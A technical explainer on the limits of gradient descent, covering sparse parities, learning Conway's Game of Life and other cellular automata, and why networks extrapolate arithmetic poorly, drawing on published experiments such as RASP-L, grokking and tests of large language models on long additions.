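This doesn't contradict the bounds above, because those apply to gradients averaged over many examples. The gradient for a single example is (p_w(x) − y) g(x), from which the label y can be recovered exactly. Averaging cancels such details. In the proof, some weights serve as memory and the rest of the network computes on the stored values. Abbe and Sandon design the starting weights so that each gradient step writes chosen values into the memory, and the network can then run Gaussian elimination or any other efficient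 method on them.

Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to train a network this way. The learning algorithm is already in the starting weights, and gradient descent only runs it. But the proof means that no one can show gradient descent fails on parities without assuming some further condition, such as large batches, noisy gradients or ordinary random starting weights.

### The price of a sparse parity

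Gradient descent can learn a parity if the secret subset is small. Abbe and colleagues report from earlier work that two-layer networks need about n^(k−1) examples to learn a parity of k bits among n. Each example takes about n operations, so the training time grows as n^k. With n = 1,000, adding one bit to the subset lengthens the description by about 10 bits and multiplies the training time by a thousand. Since 2^10 is about a thousand, the training time roughly doubles with every bit of description, much as it would in an exhaustive search through the subsets. An ideal learner with the universal prior would make at most about 10 more mistakes because of those 10 bits.

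For most of this time, accuracy stays at chance while the weights slowly improve. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026), a later analysis of such runs, traces the explanation to Boaz Barak and colleagues, who identified what they call a Fourier gap. The gradient is slightly larger for inputs in the subset than for the others, and many small steps amplify the difference. With 100 inputs and a subset of three, the relevant correlations at the start of training are on the order of 1/100 for inputs in the subset and 1/10,000 for the rest.

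*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) measured which parities current architectures can learn in practice. The secret subset contained half of the d bits. Paren trained a plain multilayer network (MLP) and a small transformer for 10,000 steps. With 8,000 examples, both reliably learned parities up to d = 16. With 80,000 examples, the MLP reached d = 22. Only about 700,000 subsets contain 11 of 22 bits, so even at d = 22 the secret subset can be specified in less than 20 bits.

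The transformer did worse with more data. With new examples at every step, it learned nothing above d = 10. At d = 18, it memorised a training set of 2,400 examples (99% correct) but got only 54% on new inputs. With 80,000 examples, it reached just 51% on the training set itself. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, the transformer reached perfect accuracy at d = 18 with 80,000 examples. The extra data had slowed training but hadn't lowered the accuracy the transformer could eventually reach. Paren suggests that more varied data may weaken the gradient's signal relative to its noise, but hasn't tested this.

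When some labels were wrong, the transformer lost less accuracy than the MLP, which often memorised the errors. The transformer was more sensitive to the size of the parity. The architectures alone may not explain these differences, because the transformer had about 35 times as many weights and Paren trained it with different settings.

### Building up a function in stages

A large parity becomes much easier to learn if the target also contains smaller products of the same bits. These products lower the target's leap, which is the number of new bits the network has to learn at once. Abbe and colleagues trained a network with 100 inputs and 300 hidden units on the sum of x₁ and the products of the first five, nine and fourteen bits, so the new bits come in groups of one, four, four and five.

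The network learned the terms in this order, after roughly 100, 100³, 100³ and 100⁴ examples, and the loss stayed flat between the drops. On its own, the product of fourteen bits has leap 14, and the conjecture predicts that learning it would take about 100¹³ examples. The shorter products help because learning each one identifies bits used in the next.

Even without such terms, a teacher can provide the intermediate results as extra labels. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested this with sets of k small images, each showing a line that sloped up or down. The label was the parity of the number of lines with a given slope. They trained one network on this label alone for 20,000 steps, and another for 2,500 steps with the slope of each line as an additional label. The gap in accuracy grew quickly with k, until the network with only the final label made no progress.

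*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) analyses a simple transformer that writes intermediate results before its answer. Kim and Suzuki arrange the k secret bits in a tree, and each step computes the parity of two earlier values. One gradient update is enough to learn the whole parity if training provides the correct value at every step. If training provides only the final answer, no method that relies on approximate gradients is guaranteed to learn the parity in a reasonable number of steps.

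To learn the parity of 16 bits among 32, a learner given only the final label has to find the right subset among about 600 million. With the intermediate labels, it only has to find the right pair among 496 at the first step, and among about a thousand at most at later steps. Kim and Suzuki make the task even easier, since their transformer has the parity of two values built in and only has to learn which positions to combine. They also prove that it can learn without being given the correct values at every step, if it uses additional data to check its own intermediate results.

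The intermediate variables in a causal chain can play the same role. If the data include them, gradient descent can learn each mechanism from its direct causes. With only the first causes and the final effect, it has to learn the combined function, which may be far harder even though its description is barely longer.

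## Why do networks struggle with the Game of Life and other cellular automata?

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at once by the same fixed rule. The current states of a cell and its neighbours directly determine the cell's next state, and the data can include every intermediate state in this causal chain. In the best-known example, John Conway's Game of Life, each cell is live or dead and has eight neighbours. A cell is live at the next step if it has exactly three live neighbours, or if it is live now and has exactly two. Otherwise it is dead.

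In the Game of Life, a cell's next state depends only on its current state (two possibilities) and its number of live neighbours (nine possibilities, from 0 to 8). The rule is therefore a table of 18 entries, one bit each. A program that runs any such rule for a million steps needs those 18 bits, some fixed instructions for counting and repeating, and about 20 bits for the number of steps.

Saying that a network can "do" Life can mean any of four things: some setting of its weights represents the rule, gradient descent learns the rule from examples, the trained network can infer a new rule from a few frames, or it can predict many steps ahead without an error. Success at one of these does not imply success at the others.

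### Twenty-five weights are enough

A dead cell comes alive only if it has exactly three live neighbours, so as the number of live neighbours goes from 0 to 8, its next state rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. A single ReLU applied to the count can only rise or only fall, so the network has to combine at least two, with one cancelling the other when the count exceeds three.

Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, give weights that do this. Let n be the number of live neighbours and s the cell's own state, with 1 for live. Then

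a = ReLU(n + s − 2), b = ReLU(n + s/10 − 3), next state = ReLU(a − 10b).

For a dead cell with three live neighbours, a = 1 and b = 0, so the result is 1. With four live neighbours, a = 2 and b = 1, so a − 10b is negative and the result is 0. For a live cell with three live neighbours, a = 2 and b = 0.1, so the result is 1. The results for the remaining cases are also correct. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every cell and needs only 25 of them, including two that sharpen the final output.

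### Lottery tickets

Springer and Kenyon trained 64 copies of this minimal network from random starting weights, each on a million random boards. Only three copies (4.7%) learned the rule exactly. More than half succeeded when the layers were three times as wide.

"It's Hard for Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life" relates the difficulty of training small networks on Life to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2018. The hypothesis is that a large network trains well because it happens to contain a small subnetwork with lucky starting weights. A rough calculation makes this plausible for Life. The network of triple width has six filters in its first layer and three units in its second. Each of the 15 pairs of filters can be combined with any of the three units, so the network contains 45 copies of the minimal network. If each copy had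 an independent 4.7% chance of learning the rule, at least one would succeed 89% of the time. The copies share filters, so their chances aren't independent and the true figure is probably lower.

Small changes to the starting weights could also make training fail. Springer and Kenyon took starting weights that had led to a solution, flipped the sign of one randomly chosen weight and trained again. About 20% of these runs failed, and more than half failed with four to six flips. When they flipped one sign in a finished solution and resumed training, about 90% of the runs failed to recover. So a network with 24 of its 25 weights already right was not much more likely to succeed than one with random weights.

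Success also depended on the density of live cells in the training boards. With 35% of the cells live, 14% of the minimal networks succeeded, about three times the rate at 30% and twice the rate at 40%. Springer and Kenyon suspect that the best density is near 38%, where the share of cells live at the next step peaks at about 37%. On boards with 10% live cells, that share is only about 5%, so a network that always predicts "dead" is right about 95% of the time. The few cells that could correct it contribute little to the gradient.

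### Several steps at once

Springer and Kenyon also trained networks to predict the board two to five steps ahead without the boards in between. For two steps, no minimal network succeeded, and the success rate passed half only when networks were four times the minimal width. For three or more steps, fewer than half succeeded even at 24 times the minimal width. Wide networks did better on four steps than on three, which Springer and Kenyon could not explain.

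A feed-forward network needs a new copy of the rule for every step, so each additional step adds 23 weights to the minimal network. The network also has to learn a function of more cells, since a cell's state depends on 9 cells one step earlier, 25 two steps earlier and 49 three steps earlier. As with parity, leaving out the intermediate results makes a short rule much harder to learn.

The additional weights are only one obstacle. In *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning*, Bibin and Dereventsov (2024) tried minimal networks that apply the same 23 weights at every step, and networks with separate weights for each step. Neither kind learned three or more steps, whatever the optimiser or starting weights. For one step, they compared training on random boards with training on a single board they designed to contain the important patterns in several orientations. The designed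 board raised the success rate of networks with a tanh first layer from 60% to 95% under SGD with momentum, and from 89% to 96% under the Adam optimiser.

### A better activation function

The low success rate for one step depends heavily on the ReLU. *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics* (Ahmed and Davis, 2026) gave the minimal architecture a quadratic activation function, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x², and let gradient descent adjust its coefficients. The network learned Life in all 128 training runs, compared with none of 16 runs with ReLUs. The ReLU result is compatible with Springer and Kenyon's rate of 4.7%.

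A quadratic function suits Life because it can rise and fall on its own. In fact, a cell is live at the next step exactly when

(n + s/2 − 3)² < ½.

One filter and one square are therefore enough, apart from the final threshold.

But the ability to rise and fall does not explain all of the difference. A leaky ReLU, which replaces the flat part of the ReLU with a gentle slope, never falls, yet 4 of 16 runs with it succeeded. With the slope fixed at ¼, 59% of 128 runs succeeded, and with a slope that training could adjust, 97% did. One likely reason is that an ordinary ReLU has zero gradient wherever its input is negative. If a unit's input becomes negative on every example, the unit stops learning, and a minimal network has no spare units to replace it.

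The tanh results are also a reason not to rank activation functions by name alone. Ahmed and Davis report no successes in 16 runs with tanh, while most of Bibin and Dereventsov's tanh networks succeeded. The set-ups differ in several ways. For example, Bibin and Dereventsov used tanh only in the first layer, with a ReLU after it.

Ahmed and Davis argue that learning Life looks like a search for lucky weights only when the network's inductive bias doesn't fit the rule. Their results support this for one step of Life. The success rate ranged from zero to 100% across the ten activation functions they tested. Description length can't explain this difference, because the rule takes 18 bits in every case and choosing an activation function takes little more than three. The quadratic network succeeded from every random start, so good starting weights became less important.

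However, this activation function suits Life better than it suits most similar rules. For either state of the centre cell, Life's output changes only twice as the number of live neighbours goes from 0 to 8. If we fill in the 18 entries of the rule table at random, the output changes four times on average for each state, so a single hump is usually not enough.

Networks of logic gates can also learn Life exactly. *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata* (Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues, 2025) gave each gate a probability for each of the 16 possible operations on two bits, adjusted these probabilities by gradient descent, and then kept each gate's most probable operation. The resulting circuit ran Life without errors on boards larger than those used in training. But the training data contained all 512 possible patches of 3 × 3 cells, so the network did not have to infer any missing cases.

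Gradient descent found an exact circuit with 336 working gates. Listing the gates' operations at four bits each takes 1,344 bits, more than a plain table of the 512 answers and far more than the 18-bit table.

### Inferring a rule from eight frames

In all of these experiments, the rule was the same in training and testing. In *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, Guo and Liu (2026) tested whether a network can infer an unfamiliar rule from observations. They divided the 262,144 rules into two halves and trained on only one. The network received eight consecutive frames of an 8 × 8 board whose edges wrap around, and had to predict the next eight.

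The observed frames contain 448 cell updates. Guo and Liu kept only test cases where these updates include every combination of cell state and neighbour count needed for the prediction. A short program could solve all of these cases by recording the outcome of each combination and then looking up the answer.

Guo and Liu count a rollout as correct only if all 512 predicted cells are right. A standard convolutional network predicted 96.3% of cells correctly one step ahead but got only 18.9% of rollouts right on unseen rules. If errors were spread at random, 96.3% accuracy per cell would leave about four correct rollouts in a billion, so the errors must be concentrated in certain cases.

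The same kind of network completed every rollout when it was trained on Life alone, so the number of steps does not explain its problem with unseen rules. Because cells are either 0 or 1, a network that computes the rule exactly can repeat it indefinitely without the small errors that might accumulate in a continuous system.

Standard transformers also learned Life perfectly, but larger ones did not reliably infer new rules. Models of four sizes, from 0.17 to 6.6 million weights, completed on average 26%, 86%, 37% and 53% of rollouts on unseen rules. At each of the two largest sizes, one run in three never did better than a predictor that ignores the observed frames, which completes 4.1%. In further runs of the largest model, those stuck at this level stayed there even with five times as many training steps. The runs that learned were about as accurate on unseen rules as on rules from the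 training half, so they were inferring the rule rather than recalling it.

Two transformers from earlier research on cellular automata, LifeGPT and AutomataGPT, had similar problems. Guo and Liu retrained both under their own conditions, so the results are not those of the original models. LifeGPT predicted at least 99.8% of cells correctly in each of three runs, but completed 95%, 51% and 47% of rollouts. AutomataGPT predicted about 94% of cells correctly and completed 16% of rollouts.

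### Putting cause and effect together

A transformer reads the board as a list of cells, row by row and frame by frame. Many language models use rotary positions, which encode how far apart two items are in a list. On an 8×8 board with wraparound edges, most cells have their left neighbour in the previous frame 65 places back. For a cell in the first column, the left neighbour is at the other end of the row, 57 places back, so the network can't identify the left neighbour by distance alone.

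With these positions, a small transformer completed only 39.1% of Life rollouts, and 95% of its errors were on border cells. When Guo and Liu encoded the row and column separately, the same transformer completed every rollout. Learned positions, which give each place in the list its own code, also worked. On unseen rules, encoding the row and column separately raised a medium-sized transformer's score from 82.6% to 99.3% but did not help the small one.

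To infer a new rule, the network also has to connect each observed situation with its outcome one frame later. Guo and Liu made this easier by giving each cell's token the cell's 3 × 3 neighbourhood in the previous frame. This added only 704 weights to the small transformer and raised its score on unseen rules from 25.8% to 99.9%. Using filters that span two adjacent frames raised the convolutional network's score from 18.9% to 99.7%.

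An even smaller transformer, with about 2,600 weights, stores each situation together with the state that followed it, so finding a matching situation also retrieves that state. It completed every test rollout in all three runs.

All these changes give the network information about the causal structure, either which cells are the direct causes or which frame contains their effect. The network still has to learn the 18-bit table, and with this help it usually does. The experiments therefore suggest that the main difficulty for gradient descent here is finding which of the hundreds of cells are causally related, rather than learning the table.

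Guo and Liu also built a harder test where the observed frames lack an entry the network needs. Under every rule in this test, a live cell and a dead cell have opposite outcomes when they have three or four live neighbours, so the missing entry is the opposite of one the network can observe. The smallest transformer, which had been perfect on unseen rules, completed only 42.2% of these rollouts. It reached 99.5% with four rounds of attention instead of one and a loss that gave the relevant cells more weight.

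The networks also needed enough relevant examples. These occur naturally in about two of every 10,000 sequences, so Guo and Liu made them 10% of the training data. A related transformer that trained three times as long on the natural mixture still did worse. Although the regularity can be stated in one line, how easily the network learned it depended on how often it was useful.

### Finishing one frame before the next

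Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it gradually. The usual version in Guo and Liu's experiments denoises all eight future frames together, so it computes later frames from earlier ones that may still change. It completed 24.9% of Life rollouts and none on unseen rules.

Guo and Liu then trained a deeper diffusion model on Life and compared two ways of generating frames with the same weights. The model completed 42.2% of rollouts when it generated all frames together and 99.9% when it finished each frame before starting the next. The weights already contained the rule for one step, but the usual procedure did not apply it in the right order.

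For simulated billiard balls that move without colliding, the order hardly mattered. The same architecture completed 99.2% of rollouts with all frames together and 100% with one frame at a time. A ball's position eight steps ahead follows directly from its current position and velocity. Life generally has no such shortcut, so the network has to work through the intermediate boards.

Generating one frame at a time helps only if each frame requires little computation. When Guo and Liu showed the model only every second board of Life, it still completed 99.1% of rollouts. When they showed it only every fourth board, it failed on most rollouts. As in Springer and Kenyon's experiments, gradient descent had trouble combining several applications of a rule it could learn when applied once.

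On unseen rules, changing the order was not enough. The table gives Guo and Liu's main results, averaged over three runs. The diffusion model in the last three rows includes further changes that help it use the observed frames.

| Model | Life, rollouts completed | Unseen rules, rollouts completed |
|---|---|---|
| standard convolutional network | 100% | 18.9% |
| convolutional network with filters over two frames | 100% | 99.7% |
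| small transformer | 100% | 25.8% |
| small transformer with previous neighbourhoods | 100% | 99.9% |
| diffusion model, all frames together | 32.0% | 4.5% |
| same weights, one frame at a time | 100% | 27.9% |
| same architecture, trained for one frame at a time | 100% | 99.4% |

### Recovering a hidden entry

Training on several steps can also help a network, because later steps contain evidence about earlier ones. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, used this to test whether a transformer can recover part of a rule that is missing from its training labels. The automaton is a row of 101 cells, and each cell's next state is the parity (XOR) of itself and its two neighbours, so there are eight possible input patterns. Gray removed one pattern from the loss wherever it occurred, so the network was never corrected directly on it.

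The network had to predict four steps in a row, feeding its own predicted probabilities into each new step. A wrong answer for the hidden pattern therefore caused errors in other cells one step later, where the loss did apply. Gray solved the corresponding linear equations and found that two steps always provide enough information to determine the missing outputs, while one step provides none.

The training patterns most similar to the hidden one differ from it by one bit and so have the opposite output, which means that predicting from similarity gives the wrong answer. Gray proves that nearest-neighbour predictors and several other similarity-based methods must fail. At first the transformer also got nearly every hidden case wrong, as we would expect if it were biased towards low sensitivity. In some runs its accuracy on the hidden pattern later rose sharply, but only once it was right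 on more than about 85% of the other cases.

Success varied between patterns and random seeds. Gray counted a run as successful if the network got at least 70% of the hidden cases right. After 50 passes through the data, 8 of 80 runs had succeeded, four on each of two patterns. Gray then trained on the other six patterns for 220 passes, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. Runs with all ten seeds succeeded on four of these patterns, while three runs succeeded on the fifth and four on the sixth.

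A second rule uses five cells and has 32 possible patterns, of which Gray hid eight. All ten runs recovered them when the network passed its predicted probabilities from step to step. Only one of ten did when the network first rounded each prediction to 0 or 1, which gives gradient descent a cruder signal. None did when training covered only one step, and accuracy on the hidden patterns was then 63.1%, about the same as always guessing their most common output.

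The number of hidden patterns also mattered. All ten runs still succeeded with 14 of the 32 patterns hidden, but none did with 16 hidden.

Gray's results show that a transformer can use indirect evidence to fill a gap in a rule, but not that it prefers short rules. The five-cell rule has a short formula, while most of the 256 ways to fill its eight gaps produce rules that need longer ones. A learner that strongly preferred short formulas could have guessed how to fill the gaps from single steps alone, but the transformer did not.

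## Why do networks extrapolate arithmetic badly?

A network that has learned to square small numbers usually gets large ones wrong, even though the program `x*x` works for all of them. Numbers can always get larger than those in the training data, whereas a cell in the Game of Life is always live or dead, so a network that has learned that rule never receives an unfamiliar value. When a network receives numbers as strings of digits, the problem is instead that larger numbers make longer inputs.

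### Straight lines outside the training range

The graph of a ReLU unit with a single input has two straight pieces and one bend. A network with one hidden layer adds up many such graphs, so its output is a chain of straight pieces that continues as a straight line beyond the last bend.

Suppose such a network fits x² closely for x between −1 and 1. The slope of x² at x = 1 is 2, so the network's last piece has a slope of about 2. If this piece continues without a bend, the network predicts about 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 at x = 3 instead of 9, and about 19 at x = 10 instead of 100.

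The network could have more bends beyond x = 1, but no training example would put them in the right places. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that for very wide two-layer networks the slope along any ray from the origin approaches a constant, with a difference of order 1/t at distance t. In their experiments, practical networks became almost perfectly straight as soon as they left the training range. They failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, cosines and square roots. (The theorem is about distant points. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, finds quadratic behaviour at unfamiliar points close to the origin.)

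The function sin(x) takes six characters to write, or 48 bits. In *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) trained networks with 512 hidden units to fit it for x between −5 and 5. Outside this range, the ReLU networks continued in a straight line and the tanh networks levelled off. Ziyin and colleagues prove that ReLU and tanh networks of any depth must eventually do this, whatever their weights, so better training can't prevent it.

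Smoother activation functions don't necessarily help either. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a measurement where a network using GELU, an activation function common in transformers, diverged on both sides. A single GELU unit rises on one side and flattens out on the other, but a network contains units that rise in each direction, which is probably why it diverged on both sides.

ReLU networks can extrapolate linear functions. Xu and colleagues prove that a very wide network can learn a linear function of d inputs everywhere from 2d well-chosen examples, two in opposite directions along each of d perpendicular axes. A large random sample also works if it covers all directions. Errors were much larger when one input stayed constant during training or some inputs had only one sign. So even if a causal mechanism is linear, a network may extrapolate it correctly only if the causes varied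 in every direction in the training data.

### Units that can multiply

One fix is to give the network an activation function that matches the target function. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, two-layer networks that used x² extrapolated quadratic functions well, but four-layer networks did not, because repeated squaring produces higher-degree polynomials.

Ziyin and colleagues point out that sine, the obvious activation function for learning periodic functions, is hard to train because it creates many local minima. They propose x + sin²(ax)/a, which they call Snake. Its slope, 1 + sin(2ax), is periodic but never negative, so the function never decreases. A Snake network trained on a sine wave continued it outside the training range with the right frequency, though the amplitude was slightly off.

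Xu and colleagues apply the same idea to graph networks, which pass information between connected points. To find the shortest path to a point, a program adds each neighbour's distance to the length of the connecting edge, then takes the minimum. If the architecture already takes the minimum, the network only has to learn the addition, which is linear. With suitable training data, such networks also worked on graphs with sizes and edge lengths not seen in training.

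In 2018, Andrew Trask and colleagues at DeepMind designed a more general component, the neural arithmetic logic unit (NALU). One part of it computes a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights that tend towards −1, 0 or 1, so it can add and subtract exactly. The other part does the same with logarithms:

exp(Σ_i w_i log(|x_i| + ε)) = Π_i (|x_i| + ε)^(w_i).

A weight of 1 multiplies by an input and a weight of −1 divides by it. The small number ε keeps the unit from taking the logarithm of zero. A gate between 0 and 1 mixes the two parts. With the right weights, the unit works for numbers far outside the training range.

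Gradient descent often doesn't find those weights. Each weight is the product of two S-shaped functions, tanh(a) · σ(b). To reach 0.99, a has to be about 3 and b about 5.3. Both curves are nearly flat there, so the weight moves only 1% as much as a does, and half a percent as much as b does. The logarithm also discards signs, so the unit gives the same output for 2 × 3 and −2 × 3. If a weight is near −1 while its input is 0.001, the output is about a thousand times too large, and so is the gradient.

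Andreas Madsen and Alexander Johansen found in 2020 that NALU often failed to learn multiplication. Their replacement multiplies factors of the form wx + 1 − w, each of which equals x when w = 1 and equals 1 when w = 0. It avoids NALU's logarithm and trains more reliably, but it can't divide.

### Carries and positions

A language model receives a number as a string of digits or short groups of digits. Longer numbers use the same digits as shorter ones, so for a transformer trained on short sums, extrapolating means adding longer numbers. Researchers call this length generalisation.

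To produce one digit of a sum, the network has to find the two digits in the same column and determine whether a carry arrives from the right. That carry can start many columns away. For example, 44444 + 55555 is 99999, but 44444 + 55556 is 100000, so changing the last digit of one number changes every digit of the answer.

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* tested standard transformers trained from scratch. They did no better than chance on sums even five tokens longer than those in training. Two changes to the format helped. Index hints label the digits with letters, so the network can find the right column by matching letters instead of counting positions. Writing the answer from right to left removes the need to look ahead. A column produced a carry exactly when its two digits add up to more than the digit just written, so the network can work out the carry from those three digits.

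With index hints alone, transformers generalised to longer random sums but failed when carries ran through the whole number. A carry passes through a column only if its digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten. A network that checks just the next three columns is therefore wrong on only about one digit in 2,000, so random training sums do little to teach it the full rule. When the training data included carries of every length equally often, transformers generalised even when the answer was written in normal order.

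Other fixes change how the network encodes positions. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024) introduces Abacus embeddings, which number each digit by its place within its own number. The numbering starts from a random offset so that training also covers high positions. *Position Coupling* (2024) gives digits in the same column the same position. The FIRE encoding, which rescales distances to the length of the input, did best in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024). All runs in that paper fitted the training data about equally well, but their accuracy on longer sums varied greatly. *Arbitrary-Length Generalization for Addition in a Tiny Transformer* (2024) instead uses two-digit examples built to represent the process of addition.

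| Repair | Longest numbers in training | Longest numbers in testing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| index hints with reversed answers | over 40 digits | 50 digits | most runs perfect |
| FIRE encoding | 40 digits | 100 digits | nearly perfect in the best of 10 runs |
| Abacus embeddings | 20 digits | 100 digits | about 99% correct |
| position coupling | 30 digits | 200 digits | successful |
| specially built examples | 2 digits | 1,000 digits | 100% correct |

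As in the experiments with cellular automata, much of the difficulty is finding the direct causes of each output. Most of these fixes encode which digits belong together. *Position Coupling* acknowledges that its method supplies a structure people already know, and leaves open how a network could discover an unknown one.

### Description length in the transformer's own language

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* proposes a general rule for when a transformer will generalise to longer inputs. It uses RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP, a language that Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav designed in 2021 to describe transformer computations. A RASP-L program has no loops, and each line corresponds to at most one layer. It can compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but it can't do other arithmetic with positions, such as halving them.

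According to the RASP-L conjecture, a transformer trained until it fits its data is likely to generalise to longer inputs if three conditions hold. One set of weights must be able to solve the task at every length, the solution must have a simple RASP-L program, and the training data must be varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fits them but fails on other inputs. A possible explanation is that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the data, which would be the minimum description length principle with RASP-L as the code.

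The conjecture's predictions differ from those based on program length in Python. The same Python program copies a string whether or not its symbols repeat. In RASP-L, a string without repeats is easy to copy, because the network can look up the last symbol it wrote and output the one that follows it. If symbols repeat, this lookup is ambiguous and the program would need exact positions. Transformers trained on strings of up to 40 different symbols copied strings of 50 perfectly, but failed to generalise when there were only two symbols. They also generalised on counting, sorting and finding the most common symbol, which all have short RASP-L programs, but not on parity, which has no known short RASP-L program.

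A scratchpad, where the network writes down intermediate results, can change the prediction. If the network writes the running parity after each 1, every new step has a short RASP-L program. With index hints and this scratchpad, all models trained on up to 40 bits computed the parity of 50 bits perfectly. A scratchpad that needs a longer program than the original task makes networks generalize worse to longer inputs, as it did when the task was to find the most common symbol.

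*Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) puts the repetition inside the network. Addition, parity and copying with repeats are easy to express if the network can run a RASP-L program as many times as the input requires. Transformers that looped this way generalised better to longer inputs than the alternatives tested.

However, nobody can in general compute the shortest RASP-L program for a training set, so the conjecture can't predict how varied the data must be or how far a network will generalise. Some methods that transformers can carry out efficiently, such as linear regression, are hard to express in RASP-L. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that a short program makes a task easy to learn. A large transformer with random weights mixes many computations together, and the right one may not stand out enough for gradient descent to strengthen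 it.

### Guarantees for an ideal learner

RASP-L has no complete formal definition, so it is hard to prove that no RASP-L program can solve a given task. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter language called C-RASP, whose programs count how often a condition has held so far and compare the counts. The paper extends C-RASP with limited information about positions.

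They prove that if a task has such a program, an idealised learner eventually generalises. The learner is given the correct outputs for all inputs up to length n/2. It then picks a transformer that fits them with nearly the lowest possible complexity, where complexity is a sum of terms such as depth, precision and weight size. The limit on complexity leaves only finitely many algorithms. Each wrong one fails at some length, so once n is large enough, only algorithms that are right up to length n remain.

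The guarantee does not cover adding long numbers. Huang and colleagues show that in the transformers their theory describes, the second half of an input of length 2N can depend on only about log N bits from the first half. Copying a random string of N bits requires all N, which is more than this limit allows. Addition runs into the same limit, roughly because adding zero to a number copies it.

They then trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They had found programs for 13 of 17 simple formal languages, and the transformers generalised on these. They proved that no such program exists for the other four, and the transformers failed to generalise on those. One of the four contains the strings where the last symbol other than e is b. A short Python program can check this, and many causal systems work the same way, such as a light that stays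 on until someone touches the switch again.

A guarantee for large enough n may require impractically long training inputs. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) proves that, for one simple class of C-RASP programs, a learner that always picks the least complex program that fits the data needs inputs of length at most about 3T², where T is the largest number in the true program, or 30,000 symbols when T = 100. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports from earlier work that no computable bound exists for C-RASP in general.

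Zetzsche and colleagues also address an apparent counterexample, parity on inputs with at most 50 ones. A C-RASP program can compute this by checking whether the number of ones is 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 50. The theory therefore predicts that transformers will eventually generalise, but in experiments they don't.

The new proof gives an upper bound on the number of training examples that grows exponentially with the length of the program. The parity program's length grows in proportion to the largest allowed count k, so its bound is exponential in k. A program that checks whether there are more than k ones needs only about log₂ k bits to specify k, so its bound is a power of k. In the experiments, transformers generalised almost perfectly on the counting task and failed on parity. An upper bound can't prove that parity needs so many examples, but the results fit the idea that programs must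 be short in the transformer's own language, C-RASP. Parity is short in Python, as `sum(x)%2`, because Python has a remainder operation, which C-RASP lacks.

### Learning to add on a circle

Huang and colleagues' ideal learner always picks a network of nearly minimal complexity. Gradient descent may first find a more complex network that fits the data and replace it with a simpler one much later. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described this in 2022 and called it grokking.

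In a 2023 study, Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised the training pairs within about 1,500 passes through the data but still failed on the rest. After roughly 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the other pairs rose sharply, and it soon got almost all of them right.

The network had learned to place the numbers on circles. On one circle, the number n sits at the angle 2πkn/113 for some whole number k. To add a and b, the network combines their sines and cosines through the identity

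cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

and the matching one for the sine. It then gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is highest when c is the correct remainder. With a single circle, the best wrong answer scores only 0.0015 less than the right one. The network used five values of k and added up the scores, which widens the gap because an answer that nearly matches on one circle is usually far off on another.

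This circuit formed gradually while accuracy on new pairs was still poor. Weight decay favoured it because it could fit the data with smaller weights, and the weights that stored memorised answers slowly shrank. Accuracy jumped as the last of those weights disappeared. Without weight decay, the network in this set-up kept its memorised answers, though other researchers have since seen grokking without weight decay in other tasks.

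In this case the solution with a small norm also has a short description. Listing the 3,831 training answers takes about 26,000 bits, while the rule `(a+b)%113` takes 72. But the network has not learned to add numbers in general. Each number from 0 to 112 is a separate token, with no token for larger numbers, and a different modulus would need different angles.

### Long sums in large language models

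Large language models have seen far more arithmetic than these small networks, and they handle short sums well. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested four models with 7 to 70 billion weights, none trained specially for arithmetic, and they got 98.5% to 100% of simple additions right.

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, tested models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 100 random sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. Without code, the accuracy of every model fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. (Some of these models can reason before they answer, so the test doesn't isolate what they compute without intermediate steps.)

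Most errors were in aligning digits or carrying, the two parts of addition where small transformers also make mistakes. In some, the model shifted one number by a few places before adding. In others, it carried when a column added up to 9, or failed to carry when a column added up to 10. These two kinds of mistake account for 92% of the errors of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 88% of those of Claude Opus 4.1 and 63% of those of GPT-5. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three, and it was more accurate when the length was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter group at the end.

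The carrying errors look largely independent of one another. About a fifth of all columns add up to 9 or 10, so a sum of 75 digits has about 15 places where such an error can occur. If a model has a 2% chance of error at each place, it gets all 15 right about 74% of the time. The models therefore seem to have learned roughly how to carry, but they apply the rule unreliably, whereas a program that contains the rule applies it the same way every time.

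Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, because it usually wrote a short Python script. Its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from miscopying the result. This shows that the model can write the program for addition, but not that its weights carry it out reliably.

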